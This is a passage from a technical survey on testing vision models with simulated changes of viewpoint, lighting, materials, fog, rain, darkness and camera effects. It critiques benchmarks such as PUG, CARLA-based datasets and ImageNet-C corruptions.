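Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered a training set of about half a million images. It contained 40 objects from each of 11 categories, with 1,000 random combinations of camera and lights per object. Each image had one to four lights, with ten numbers describing the camera and 11 describing each light. Every object had the same plain material and background, so only shape could distinguish the categories. The test images used the same ranges of camera and light settings, so there was no distribution shift.

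A standard network, ResNet, classified 75% of the test images correctly, and a vision transformer 58%. The errors did not cluster at any particular viewpoint. Madan and colleagues then used a program, CMA-Search, to look for errors close to images that a network had classified correctly. The program tries a batch of small changes to the camera or the lights, moves towards the most damaging ones and repeats, while staying within the training range. For ResNet-18, changing the camera caused errors in 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% of the parameters' range. Changing the lights caused errors in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. For the vision transformer, the rates were 85% for the camera and 65% for the lights.

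Because the search looks for the worst nearby image, these rates don't measure how often a random small movement causes an error. The networks were also mediocre to begin with. If they already get a quarter of all images wrong, it is not very surprising that most of the images they get right are close to one they get wrong. Still, the experiment shows that a failure after a small change need not be due to distribution shift. A tester can allow for this by rendering every scene several times with tiny random camera movements, both before and after the main change, and comparing the averages.

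The instability seen in small networks trained on plain grey objects can also occur in large pretrained vision models. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shows that DINOv2 can assign a very different probability to "golf ball" when the crop of the photograph shifts slightly.

The evidence is less clear on whether transformers are worse than older convolutional networks such as ResNet. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), which uses real photographs sorted by what makes them unusual, found that both lose about the same amount of performance. It also found that strong data augmentation, meaning random alterations of the training images, helped with changes of appearance but made models worse on unusual shapes and 3D poses. A developer who tests only lighting and texture might therefore adopt augmentation that makes a model worse on unusual poses.

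### Changing one factor in realistic scenes

Later tests used better-looking scenes and varied more factors. PUG: ImageNet contains 88,328 images of 724 assets from 151 ImageNet categories. It varies the background, object size, texture, camera angle, object angle and light intensity one at a time. Rendering every combination would have taken about 6.6 billion images, but varying only one factor at a time means the test can't reveal interactions between factors, like the one Qiu and Yuille found with their sofa.

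All 11 models did badly. Swin, a transformer with 83.6% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, averaged 56.0% when camera yaw varied and 41.8% when camera roll varied. A vision transformer with slightly higher ImageNet accuracy (84.3%) did worse than Swin on every factor. Across the models, *PUG* found no significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and robustness. But the published table has no score for an unchanged starting scene, so these figures don't show how much accuracy fell. Some of the low scores may reflect assets that are hard for the models in any condition.

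The table shows that moving the camera and turning the object can have different effects. For yaw, every model's two scores are within 2 points of each other. For pitch, every model does clearly worse when the object tips (28.8% for DINOv2) than when the camera does (41.1%). This may be because an object tipped forward on a level floor looks odd in a way that a view from above does not, but the range of angles could also matter.

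Ge and colleagues varied conditions continuously instead of using separate settings. They rendered between 211 and 441 short videos for each of five factors: articulation (how far a door or drawer is open), lighting, visibility, zoom and pitch. The videos average 300 frames, and each changes one factor around one target object. Ge and colleagues then tested how well three detectors that accept object names as text could find the target. The detectors did better when the camera pointed down at an object than when it pointed up, perhaps because people usually photograph household objects from above. They did worse as doors and drawers opened, and Ge and colleagues suspect that existing photograph collections mostly show such furniture closed. They also did worse when the zoom was very close or very distant.

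They also checked the trends on 430 real photographs, taken at five levels of each factor. For zoom, their cameras covered only the lowest 30% of the simulated range. The curves for real and simulated images have similar shapes, which is some evidence that models are similarly sensitive to these factors in both. However, the simulated objects were only similar to the real ones, so this is not a paired test, and with 15 to 22 objects, each point on a curve is based on few photographs.

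### Newer models and viewpoint

Models have improved a great deal since these experiments, but changes in viewpoint still cause problems in recent tests. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested pretrained vision models on segmentation as the viewpoint moved further from the reference views. DINOv3, the newest DINO model tested, was generally the best. But at the most extreme viewpoints it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands, a weakness that an average over categories would have hidden.

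*PROGRESSLM* (2026) gave vision-language models a demonstration of a task and asked them to judge from an image how far the task had progressed. Most models did substantially worse when the demonstration and the image came from different viewpoints, with the largest drops among small and medium-sized models. Prompting GPT-5 to reason about progress helped only modestly when the viewpoints differed, and often reduced its accuracy when they matched. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the result may not hold for newer models. The task also requires both recognition and judgement about progress, which makes it harder to attribute the errors to vision.

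No model could be expected to name a pencil seen exactly end-on, because it looks like a small disc. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) shifts its camera positions by 10 degrees to avoid such views. It also discards objects that the classifier got right in fewer than 10% of renders or that had no clear winning label, leaving 14,789 of 46,207 objects. This filter is reasonable for testing whether a method can restore recognition from awkward angles, but it biases the set in the classifier's favour.

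### Occlusion, clutter and background

Layout changes begin with occlusion, where one object hides another. A simulator can measure it exactly by rendering the scene twice, once as it is and once without the object in front:

visibility = visible pixels of the target / pixels of the target with the obstacle removed

To vary how much of the target was visible, Ge and colleagues put a large object such as a cabinet between the camera and the target, then moved the camera around the target until all of it was visible. The detectors' performance fell steeply once less than half of the target was visible. Moving the camera also changes the viewpoint a little, so they kept the cabinet close to the camera so that a small movement would reveal the target, and they randomised the target's initial pose.

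The visibility formula weights all pixels equally, but a bicycle may be easier to recognise from a wheel and the handlebars than from an equal area of frame and saddle. Testers can account for this by averaging over many positions of the obstacle, or by reporting visibility for each part, which *LychSim* can calculate because it labels parts separately.

Clutter is harder to reduce to one number. Finding a mug among twenty other mugs is a different problem from finding it among twenty assorted objects, and *LychSim* offers crowds of a single category as a separate setting. Clutter can also distort the score. If the target is one of six chairs in a room, a detector that correctly finds all six would seem to raise five false alarms. Ge and colleagues therefore ignore a predicted box if its overlap with one of the other chairs (the shared area divided by the combined area) is more than 30%.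 In a tightly packed row of chairs, this rule could discard a real mistake, so changing the clutter may change the accuracy of the scoring as well as the difficulty of the task.

The most controlled experiment on backgrounds uses PUG: Animals, where every animal appears in every setting. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 backgrounds reached over 99% accuracy on its training images but 80% on the 14 held-out backgrounds. When trained on 30 backgrounds, it did much worse on the rest.

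But pairing every animal with every setting removes something real. Penguins live on ice and rocks, and seldom visit restaurants. If a simulator gives each background equal weight, its average score is not the accuracy to expect in use, which is

expected accuracy = Σ P(b | object) × accuracy(b)

where P(b | object) is how often the object occurs against background b. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of penguins on ice and 30% in restaurants. The equal-weight average is 60%. If 99% of the penguins it meets are on ice, the expected accuracy is 89.4%. Both numbers are useful, the first for detecting that the classifier relies on ice and the second for predicting its performance. But the second requires real data on where penguins are, which geometry can't supply. The same applies to any claim about typical clutter or occlusion.

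Some layout changes should change a model's answer. In PUG: SPAR, models had to choose between two captions, one placing an animal on the left of the picture and the other on the right. Ten vision-language models from 2023 or earlier scored between 46.7% and 52.0%, no better than guessing. Such a model would look perfectly robust in a test that moved the animal from side to side and checked only whether the output stayed the same.

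### The rendering equation

Lighting follows an equation that James Kajiya published in 1986. For a surface point x and a direction ω_o towards the camera, it is

L_o(x, ω_o) = L_e(x, ω_o) + ∫ f_r(x, ω_i, ω_o) L_i(x, ω_i) (n · ω_i) dω_i

- L_o is the light that leaves the point towards the camera, which determines the colour of the pixel.
- L_e is the light that the surface itself emits. It is zero for everything except lamps, screens and the like.
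- L_i is the light that arrives from direction ω_i.
- f_r is the fraction (strictly, a density) of that light that the surface sends on towards the camera. This is where the material comes in.
- n · ω_i is the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the surface's perpendicular, n. Light that strikes at a slant spreads over a larger area and so contributes less.
- The integral adds up all directions above the surface.

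The equation is hard to solve because L_i at one point is L_o at another. The light that reaches a tablecloth from a wall, for example, is light that left the wall, so the equation has to hold everywhere at once. Direct light from a lamp is easy to compute, because the simulator only needs to check whether anything blocks the line between the lamp and the surface. Fast renderers approximate light that has bounced off several surfaces. This form of the equation also assumes clear air and solid surfaces, and it leaves out light that scatters inside fog, skin or milk.

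Light is additive in the equation, which matters a lot for test design. Before the camera converts brightness into pixel values, the image of a room with two lamps on is the sum of the images with each lamp on alone. *Dior* (2026), which studies how to represent the light in an image separately from the materials, uses this property in its simpler synthetic scenes. It renders the contribution of each light position separately, plus one for the surroundings. Anyone with these renders can then mix lights of any strength and colour without rendering again.

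It also follows that doubling every light doubles the brightness of every point and changes nothing else, so the shadows stay where they are. A test that turns all lights up and down together is therefore close to a test of camera exposure. Ge and colleagues vary lighting this way, raising all the indoor lights at once. Their detectors improved up to the middle of the brightness range and then levelled off. This shows that dim rooms are a problem, but it doesn't show how the detectors handle low sun or a hard shadow across the object.

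PUG: ImageNet also varies light intensity, and all 11 models scored lowest on this factor, between 3.3% and 19.1%. Such low scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the darkest or brightest images a person could recognise. Alcorn and colleagues found that accuracy for the median object differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between bright, medium and dark settings, but it was only about 3% to begin with. Madan and colleagues varied the number, position, size and colour of the lights as well as their strength, so their lighting results also cover shadows and tints.

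### Lighting a scene with a photograph

*Image-based lighting* lights a scene with a panoramic photograph, which captures the mixture of light from sky, walls and reflections that hand-placed lamps rarely reproduce. The photographer records every direction at several exposures and combines them into a high-dynamic-range (HDR) image, which stores true brightness instead of cutting it off at white. The simulator wraps this panorama around the scene and treats each pixel as a distant light. In the equation, L_i becomes the brightness of the panorama in direction ω_i, or the light from another object if one is in the way.

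Rotating the panorama moves the sun, and swapping it for another can change a clear noon to an overcast afternoon. The panorama needs a high dynamic range because the sun and a white cloud may have the same value in an ordinary 8-bit photograph, which would make the scene's shadows far too weak. The method also treats all light as coming from far away. This suits a street in daylight, but a desk lamp may be 30 cm from one mug and a metre from the next, and a single panorama can't light both correctly.

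Pun, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lighting Simulation for Urban Scenes*, applied the idea to real streets with a system called LightSim. It starts from a drive recorded by a car's cameras and laser scanner, and works in four steps:

1. Software reconstructs the street and vehicles as meshes with surface colours.
2. It stitches the camera images into a panorama, and one neural network fills in the missing sky. A second network converts the result into an HDR sky, taking the sun's direction from the location and time of day when these are known.
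3. A standard renderer draws the reconstructed street under the original sky and under a new one, which shows where shadows should disappear and appear.
4. A further network uses this information to repaint the original image.

LightSim improves on the basic reconstructions described earlier, but it often fails to remove strong shadows on sunny days because the first step has already stored them as surface colour. It also gives objects fixed base materials and can't simulate street lamps or headlights, so it only covers daytime.

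Pun and colleagues validated LightSim more narrowly than a tester might hope. They had no photographs of the same moments under the new light, so they used FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. LightSim scored 87.1. A simple method that only adjusts the overall colours scored slightly better, at 85.4, even though it casts no new shadows, so FID evidently doesn't measure whether the shadows are right.

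LightSim also used its relit images for training. A detector trained on 68 real driving clips plus relit versions scored 36.6% mean average precision on 35 other real clips, up from 32.1% without the relit versions. This is good evidence that LightSim produces useful training images. Showing that it can test a detector would require something like a fixed camera on a street corner. The tester could relight a noon image from that camera to match the evening sun, then check whether the detector misses the same cars in the relit image as in a real evening photograph.

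### Roughness and metalness

Most rendering software describes an everyday material with a base colour and two numbers between 0 and 1, one of which, *roughness*, controls how sharply the surface reflects. The software treats the surface as a collection of microscopic mirrors. At low roughness they nearly all face the same way and give a clear reflection, and at high roughness they tilt in all directions and blur it. *BYO-Eval* (2025), a tool for building Blender scenes to test multimodal language models, describes a roughness of 0 as a mirror and 1 as diffuse, and uses 0.5 by default.

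*Metalness* controls how much light a surface reflects and whether it tints the reflection. A non-metal such as plastic reflects only about 4% of the light that hits it head-on, without tinting it, and gets its colour from light that enters the surface and scatters back out. A metal doesn't scatter light this way, but reflects most of what hits it and tints the reflection, which is why gold looks yellow. A tester who wants a mirror therefore has to set metalness to 1 as well as roughness to 0, because even perfectly smooth plastic reflects too little light.

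These parameters also explain why shiny objects are harder to simulate than dull ones. For a perfectly matt surface, f_r is constant and the integral is a weighted average of all the incoming light, so small errors in the surroundings mostly average out. For a mirror, f_r is zero except in a single direction, so the camera receives only the light from that direction, including any errors there. A chrome kettle in a simulated kitchen reflects the opposite wall and the window, either of which may be wrong, and lacks the reflection of the photographer that a real photo might show. Metallic objects were also a problem in 3DB. Brushed steel, velvet, skin and layered car paint need more than these two parameters, and many assets lack the extra ones.

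A tester can raise the roughness of one simulated object without changing its shape or position. The higher roughness may not make plastic look worn, though, so the tester has to compare the rendered image with photographs of worn plastic.

### When a new material changes the answer

Changing an object's pose usually doesn't change its correct label, since an upside-down bus is still a bus. Changing its materials is more likely to, because they are often part of what makes the object what it is. A golf ball without its dimples and white coating is just a ball. If a classifier labels a grey school bus a minibus, it may be relying too heavily on colour, or the label may be a reasonable one that a person would also choose.

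Physical objects have the same problem. *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025) compared how vision-language models captioned real objects and 3D-printed copies, seen from above. The strongest model, Qwen 2.5 VL, had an average CIDEr score of 1.43 on the real objects and 0.60 on the copies. CIDEr measures the overlap between a model's caption and reference captions, and can exceed 1. The study attributes the drop to the altered textures and materials, which is plausible, but depending on the reference captions, a model could also lose points for accurately describing a printed tool as a piece of plastic in the shape of a tool. Printing also changes colour, gloss and fine detail together, so the drop can't be assigned to any one of them.

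PUG: ImageNet covers objects with nine textures, including ones that no real example would have, so that a model has to recognise them by shape. People can still recognise a grass-covered elephant, so a model's failure to do so can fairly be counted as an error. The failure shows that the model depends on texture, but it is little evidence of how the model handles ordinary elephants, whose skin varies only slightly. To estimate everyday robustness, testers should use materials that the category actually comes in, such as oak, pine and painted wood for a chair.

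Another option is to choose a task whose correct answer doesn't depend on the material. A depth-estimation test like that of Nugent and colleagues can swap materials freely, because the distance to a chair is the same whether it is wood or steel. When the task is to name the object, the tester can first show the altered images to people without the original label. If many of them give the object a new name, a model that gives the same name should not be marked wrong.

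## Varying weather, darkness and the camera

A bus in fog is still labelled a bus, so bad weather avoids most of the labelling problems that new materials cause. The physics is harder to simulate, though, because fog fills all the air between the camera and the scene, and rain changes the road and the lens as well as the air. At night, so little light reaches the camera that its own flaws become visible in the image.

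### The standard fog model

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. Consider the light travelling from a bus to a camera, and call its brightness I. In a thin slice of foggy air of thickness Δd, the droplets knock a fraction βΔd of this light off course. They also redirect some daylight from the surroundings towards the camera, which pulls I towards the fog's own brightness, A. Each slice therefore changes the light by

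ΔI = −β I Δd + β A Δd

Adding up all the slices between the bus and the camera gives the standard fog model:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness of the bus in clear air, d is its distance from the camera, and t is the fraction of its light that arrives. A larger β means denser fog. The fraction t is 1 right in front of the camera, where the bus looks normal, and close to 0 far away, where everything has the brightness A.

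If two surfaces are side by side at the same distance, the fog adds the same amount to both, so the difference between them shrinks from J₁ − J₂ to t(J₁ − J₂). Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. Solving exp(−βd) = 0.05 gives a visibility of 2.996/β. Fog by definition means a visibility below 1 km (Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2019, *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*), so β must be at least about 0.003 per metre.

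| β (per metre) | Visibility | Light arriving from 25 m | From 50 m | From 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat (J = 0.1) stands 50 m away in front of a wall (J = 0.5), and the fog has brightness 0.8. In clear air the two differ by 0.4. With β = 0.03, the coat appears at 0.64 and the wall at 0.73, a difference of 0.09. With β = 0.06, the difference falls to 0.02, which a little camera noise could hide.

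The distance d has to be the straight-line distance from the camera. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, warn that the depth labels in driving datasets usually give how far ahead of the image plane an object is instead. For a pedestrian 40 degrees off to the side with a depth label of 50 m, the true distance is 50 / cos 40°, or 65 m. With β = 0.03, 14% of the light should arrive, but a program that used the depth label would let through 22%, and its fog would be too thin towards the edges of the picture.

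A simulator can compute the exact distance to every pixel, whereas someone who adds fog to a photograph has to estimate it. Dai and colleagues estimated depth from pairs of photographs, then refined the estimates using human-drawn object outlines, because errors in depth put the wrong amount of fog around the edges of objects. Hahner and colleagues added fog to 25,000 rendered street scenes with exact depth. They fine-tuned two segmentation models on these scenes, and both did better on real foggy photographs than the same models fine-tuned on photographs with artificial fog. This held even when each set had only 498 images. Exact depth is a likely reason, though the underlying scenes also differed.

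With the rendered scenes, training on the thinnest fog tried (β = 0.005) gave the best results, and training on dense fog sometimes made a model worse than no fog training at all. In a test, β has to match the fog that the model will meet, whichever setting works best for training.

### What the fog model leaves out

In the model, fog is equally dense everywhere, while real fog drifts in banks and often thins out with height. The model also uses a single value of A for the whole picture. Hahner and colleagues take A from a pixel in the image, which normally lies in a cloud. When the sky was cloudless, their program picked blue sky instead, and the fog came out bluish.

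J is the brightness of the bus on a clear day, but fog also changes the light that falls on the bus. Dense fog blocks direct sunlight and softens shadows, so a sunny photograph with artificial fog may show a hard shadow under every car. In a renderer, the tester can weaken the sun when adding fog.

The model also treats light that leaves the straight path as lost. In reality, droplets scatter some of it a second time, and it reaches the camera from a slightly different direction. This produces the glow around a street lamp. At night, a car's headlights also light up the fog just ahead of it, so the fog's brightness depends on where the lamps point. A path tracer can reproduce both effects by letting its rays change direction in mid-air, but this takes much more computation. A test with the simple model is therefore more trustworthy for daytime fog than for a foggy street at night.

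### Rain

Rain has several visual effects that don't always occur together. A road stays wet after the shower ends, and a lorry can throw water onto a windscreen under a clear sky.

A falling drop leaves a streak because it moves while the shutter is open. In the pinhole camera from the previous section, a drop at distance Z that falls at speed v during an exposure of T seconds leaves a streak f v T / Z pixels long. With f = 1,000 and an exposure of 1/100 of a second, a large drop falling at about 7 m/s leaves a streak 35 pixels long at 2 m and 3.5 pixels long at 20 m. In bright light, an exposure of 1/1,000 of a second might be enough, which would shorten the streak at 2 m to 3.5 pixels. Drops much further away are too small to see individually and act like a thin fog.

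A drop on the lens or windscreen works like a tiny, badly focused lens. It stays in the same place in the picture while the scene moves past, so it could hide a distant traffic light for many frames in a row until the wiper removes it. A test that scores each image separately would not measure how long the light was hidden.

Water fills the small gaps in asphalt and makes the surface smoother, so a wet road looks darker and reflects headlights and cars. These reflections are accurate only if the rest of the simulated street is accurate. Spray is even harder to simulate because it forms a moving cloud behind each vehicle, and the cloud's density depends on the vehicle's speed and the depth of the water. A fog model with one β for the whole scene can't represent spray.

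*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) describes a filter that imitates many of these effects on ordinary photographs. It fades and darkens the colours, draws up to three groups of 100 to 500 slanted lines, adds soft blobs for drops on the windscreen and blurs the result. It does not add reflections of cars to the road. The researchers made the filter to produce training images, where this omission may not matter much, but a test using the filter would not reveal that a detector mistakes a reflection for a second car.

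### Darkness

Night changes the number and position of the lights in a scene, as well as the amount of light. By day, a street gets most of its light from the sky. At night, the light comes from street lamps, windows and headlights, and it falls off with the square of the distance from the source, so a pedestrian 40 m from a lamp gets a quarter of the light of one 20 m away. In a darkened daytime photograph, the light still comes from the sky and the headlights are still off.

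Low light also makes the picture noisier. Light arrives in separate packets (photons), and each pixel of the sensor converts them into electrons. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count varies randomly by about √N, and the electronics add a further error σ when they read it out. The ratio of signal to noise is

SNR = N / √(N + σ²)

If σ = 5, a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons by day has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100. At night, when it collects 100 electrons, the ratio falls to about 9. Amplifying the signal brightens the picture but also amplifies the noise.

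A longer exposure collects more light but also causes more motion blur. A cyclist who crosses the road at 10 m/s, 20 m from the camera, blurs across 5 pixels in a 1/100-second exposure and across 17 pixels in a 1/30-second exposure. The exposure time therefore affects whether a detector has to work with a noisy image of the cyclist or a blurred one.

Most cameras set exposure automatically, and many game engines imitate this, which can spoil a lighting test. If the tester halves every light and the simulated camera doubles its exposure in response, the two pictures come out the same. With a real camera, the second picture would have more noise or blur. A simulator that adjusts exposure but omits noise and blur can therefore make a model look robust to darkness when the test images didn't show its effects.

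### From light to stored image

The renderer computes how much light reaches the camera from each direction. A real camera then changes this light in several stages before it saves a picture:

1. The lens bends straight lines near the edges of the picture. A common formula moves a point at distance r from the centre to r(1 + k₁r² + k₂r⁴), where k₁ and k₂ describe the lens. The lens also blurs the picture slightly and spreads light from bright lamps.
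2. The sensor collects light for as long as the shutter is open, so anything that moves leaves a blur.
3. Each pixel converts light into electrons, with the random variation described above. In most colour cameras, each pixel measures only red, green or blue.
4. The electronics amplify the signal and round it to a whole number. Anything above the maximum becomes plain white.
5. A processor fills in the missing colours, corrects for the tint of the light, smooths away some of the noise, sharpens edges and brightens the dark tones.
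6. The camera usually compresses the result, for example as a JPEG, which discards fine detail.

The order in which a program applies these effects matters. If it adds the same amount of noise to every pixel of a finished picture, as some of ImageNet-C's filters do, it skips the camera processing that turns night-time noise into coloured blotches. The fog equation belongs at the start, because I, J and A are amounts of light. Many programs instead apply it to stored pixel values, which the camera has already brightened unevenly, so the fog is somewhat wrong even if β and d are exact.

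Manufacturers seldom publish every detail of stage 5, so a simulated camera usually copies some stages and guesses or omits the rest. The tester then needs to know whether the remaining differences from the real camera affect the model.

### Using a detector to check a simulated camera

*A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* uses an object detector to compare rendered images with photographs. Pixel-by-pixel comparison fails if the camera is a centimetre out of place, so the method compares only how well the detector performs on groups of similar views.

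The trial used small red and green cones, 3.8 cm across or high, that marked a path for a model car. A motion-tracking system recorded the positions of the car and the cones in a laboratory, and the simulator rendered the same drive in a virtual copy of the room. The check then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a cone in a real image and cut out the labels in a square of 120 × 120 pixels around it. The labels show where there are cones and of which colour.
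2. Find all the other real and simulated cones whose labelled surroundings overlap with these by at least 80%. This gives one group of real views and one of simulated views with nearly the same content.
3. Run the detector and record, for each cone, how well the predicted box overlaps with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Compare the two groups of scores with the *Wasserstein distance*, the average amount by which the scores in one group would have to move to turn it into the other.
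5. Repeat for every cone and average the distances.

The Wasserstein distance can detect differences between sets of scores that have the same average. If the real scores are 0.8 and 0.8 and the simulated ones are 0.6 and 1.0, both averages are 0.8 but the distance is 0.2. The method also reports how many of the real views have a simulated match. Without this second number, a simulator could look excellent just by covering a few easy views.

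A detector trained on real images behaved almost identically in the real and simulated laboratory, while one trained on simulated images behaved very differently in the two. The camera model and the room were the same in both cases, so whether the simulated camera is good enough depends on the detector. Each detector needs its own check, and a good result may not hold after retraining.

Another experiment shows why the method compares groups of images. The researchers rendered the same drive twice, with random camera pose errors of about 1 degree and 1 cm. The images in each pair looked nearly identical, but the detector's scores on them differed noticeably. The grouped scores differed less. However, comparing groups can't establish failure agreement.

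The result is also narrow. The simulator modelled lens distortion, but the researchers switched off its noise, blur and indirect light and left their effects for later work. A lit room with brightly coloured cones is an easy test for a camera model. A tester could validate a simulated camera for night driving by repeating the procedure with real and simulated night scenes, then switching on noise and blur one at a time to see which brings the scores closer together.

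### CARLA's weather settings and the SHIFT dataset

The physical models above use units such as metres of visibility, but most settings in driving simulators don't. CARLA's *WeatherParameters.h*, the code file that stores its weather settings, limits cloudiness, precipitation and puddles to unitless numbers from 0 to 100. CARLA also has settings for fog density, wetness, wind and dust. The sun's height and direction are exceptions, since they are set as angles. Simulation software from MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, likewise sets rain and fog in percent. Its rain setting also controls wetness, puddles and ripples, so a tester can't use it alone to separate the effects of falling rain from those of a wet road.

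A precipitation value of 50 in CARLA doesn't mean 50 mm of rain per hour, and it isn't necessarily twice as severe as 25. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, ran a pedestrian detector in CARLA at fog settings of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. In heavy fog, the detector could report a pedestrian who wasn't there with a confidence as high as 0.8. The test can show how a detector's performance changes along CARLA's scale, but an engineer deciding when a car should slow down needs to know the visibility in metres.

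Testers can measure the missing number themselves by placing a white and a black panel side by side in the simulated street, 50 m from the camera, and recording the difference in brightness with and without fog. If the difference is 0.8 without fog and 0.2 with it, then t is 0.25, β is −ln(0.25)/50 = 0.028 per metre, and the visibility is about 108 m. Repeating this at 25 m and 100 m shows whether one β fits all distances. It may not, because CARLA's fog can start some way from the camera and thins with height.

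The camera's exposure has to stay fixed during this measurement, because changing the weather in CARLA may also change the camera's behaviour. CARLA passes its weather values to a component that sets the sun, fog, clouds, atmosphere and exposure together, and CARLA's *Weather.cpp* contains settings for automatic exposure.

Ready-made weather conditions often mix several changes as well. Shapiro and colleagues list the ranges from which they drew their CARLA settings:

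| Setting | Clear | Fog | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog density | 0–0.1 | 20–40 | 0–7 | 5–15 |
| Precipitation | 0–0.1 | 0–7 | 60–100 | 0–0.1 |
| Wetness | 0–10 | 60–100 | 0–40 | 0–60 |
| Dust storm | 10–50 | 0–20 | 0–20 | 10–50 |

The foggy scenes have higher wetness settings than the rainy ones, and the clear scenes contain more dust than either. The researchers wanted training images, where this variety is harmless. In a test with the same settings, a drop in accuracy between "clear" and "fog" could come from the wetness or the dust. Their method for producing matching scenes is more useful for testing. They recorded the position of every vehicle and pedestrian during a clear drive and replayed the drive in fog, in rain and at night.

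*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) is a large driving dataset made with CARLA that varies cloudiness, rain, fog, time of day and the numbers of vehicles and pedestrians. Some of its shifts are discrete, such as a clear scene versus a rainy one, and others are continuous, so a tester can track a model's performance as conditions gradually worsen. Testing this way can show whether a detector's performance declines steadily or collapses at some point, although that point is again measured on CARLA's scale.

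Simulated tests need to control traffic separately from weather. Shapiro and colleagues trained a detector on real street photographs from all conditions in the ACDC dataset, and its average precision was 53.0% in fog but only 32.3% in clear weather. They found that the clear photographs had smaller objects and more objects of kinds that are hard to detect. Comparing the two scores directly would therefore wrongly suggest that fog improves detection.

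CARLA also has no built-in snow, and *CARLA2Real* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2025) describes the simulator as mainly built on low-quality assets. The paper's tool repaints CARLA's images in the style of real photographs at 13 frames per second, using the simulator's records of geometry and materials to avoid mistakes. One of the styles comes from Cityscapes, a set of German street photographs taken in daylight and good weather. Repainting a foggy scene in this style could thin the fog, so anyone who does this should repeat the panel test afterwards.

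### Measuring artificial rain

Carmakers can also test real cameras under sprinklers. This avoids simulating the sensor, but the rain is still artificial, and its settings can be misleading even though they are in physical units. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from two European test sites. At CARISSMA in Germany, a setting of 50 mm per hour produced 31.2 mm per hour on average. At PAVIN in France, a setting of 175 mm per hour produced 139 mm per hour.

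The amount of water is only part of the problem. For drops of radius r that fall at speed v, a rainfall rate R puts a total cross-section of

3R / (4 r v)

into each cubic metre of air. If the drops are half as large and fall half as fast, they block four times as much of the view at the same rainfall rate. Sprinklers tend to err in exactly this direction. Xia and colleagues found that their artificial rain contained far too many small, slow drops, possibly because the nozzles break the water up too finely.

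They measured the rain at 45 points under a group of three nozzles, an area of 2.4 by 7.2 m, with the facility set to "drizzle". At each point a laser instrument counted the drops by size and speed. The researchers compared these counts with natural rain of the same intensity, taken from more than 10,000 one-minute samples that they had collected in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou over a year. This gave each point a realism score w. For a path along the lane, they then computed an equivalent rainfall

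R_eq = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

in which points with more natural drops count for more. The six paths that they compared ranged from 5.5 to 13.2 mm per hour, all under the same drizzle setting and less than 2.4 m apart. The two wettest paths had the least natural drops. A car that drove slightly further to the left in a second test could therefore meet quite different rain.

The equivalent rainfall is an average of measured intensities, so it doesn't establish that the simulated rain affects a camera in the same way as natural rain of that intensity. Xia and colleagues compared the effect on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They avoided camera measurements because lighting, exposure, background and image processing affect them too easily. On the two paths they recommend, the lidar's readings of a dummy 20 m away were close to those in natural rain. Their natural samples stop at 20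 mm per hour, far below the heaviest settings at the test sites.

Someone who knows the sizes and speeds of the drops can check an artificial shower against a natural one, or put the same drops into a renderer. A precipitation setting of 70 in CARLA doesn't specify drop sizes or speeds, so it can't be used for either purpose.

### Does artificial weather predict results in real weather?

Even perfectly calibrated simulated fog is useful only if models respond to it as they do to real fog. The study by Agnihotri and colleagues, introduced at the start, tests whether this holds for filters applied to photographs. It doesn't test 3D simulation, but the same design would work there too.

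The researchers tested many segmentation models trained on Cityscapes on two sets of images. The first was Cityscapes photographs with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, applied at the middle of five severity levels because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong. The second was ACDC. They scored each model by how well its labelled regions overlapped with the correct ones, then calculated how closely the two sets of scores followed a straight line. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in scores on the real ACDC images that the line accounts for.

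| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

The weakest results have plausible explanations. ImageNet-C's fog filter adds a random cloudy pattern without regard to distance, so a near car can disappear while a far one stays visible. ImageNet-C also has no rain filter, and its brightness filter is an odd stand-in for night because it makes pictures lighter.

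More surprisingly, the frost filter, which lays a semi-transparent photograph of ice over the picture, predicted scores in real fog much better than the artificial fog did. Together with the snow filter, which looked odd but was predictive, this suggests that neither an effect's name nor its appearance is a good guide to which real condition it can stand in for.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions. This goes too far, and not only because of fog and night. Strong models tend to do better than weak ones on almost any set of images, which is enough to produce a correlation. The average of the 15 filters includes noise, blur and JPEG compression, and much of its agreement with ACDC may reflect how good the models are in general. A fair baseline would be each model's score on unaltered Cityscapes photographs. If that predicted the scores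 on real snow just as well, the artificial snow would add nothing. The correlations also measure only whether the models rank in a similar order, not whether a model loses as much accuracy in artificial snow as in real snow.

A filter that makes a poor test can still be useful for training. Shapiro and colleagues further trained a segmentation model using a set of simple filters, including one for night that darkens and discolours photographs. The model's score on real night scenes rose from 57.8% to 60.6%, about the same as with a much more elaborate method that used CARLA (60.5%).

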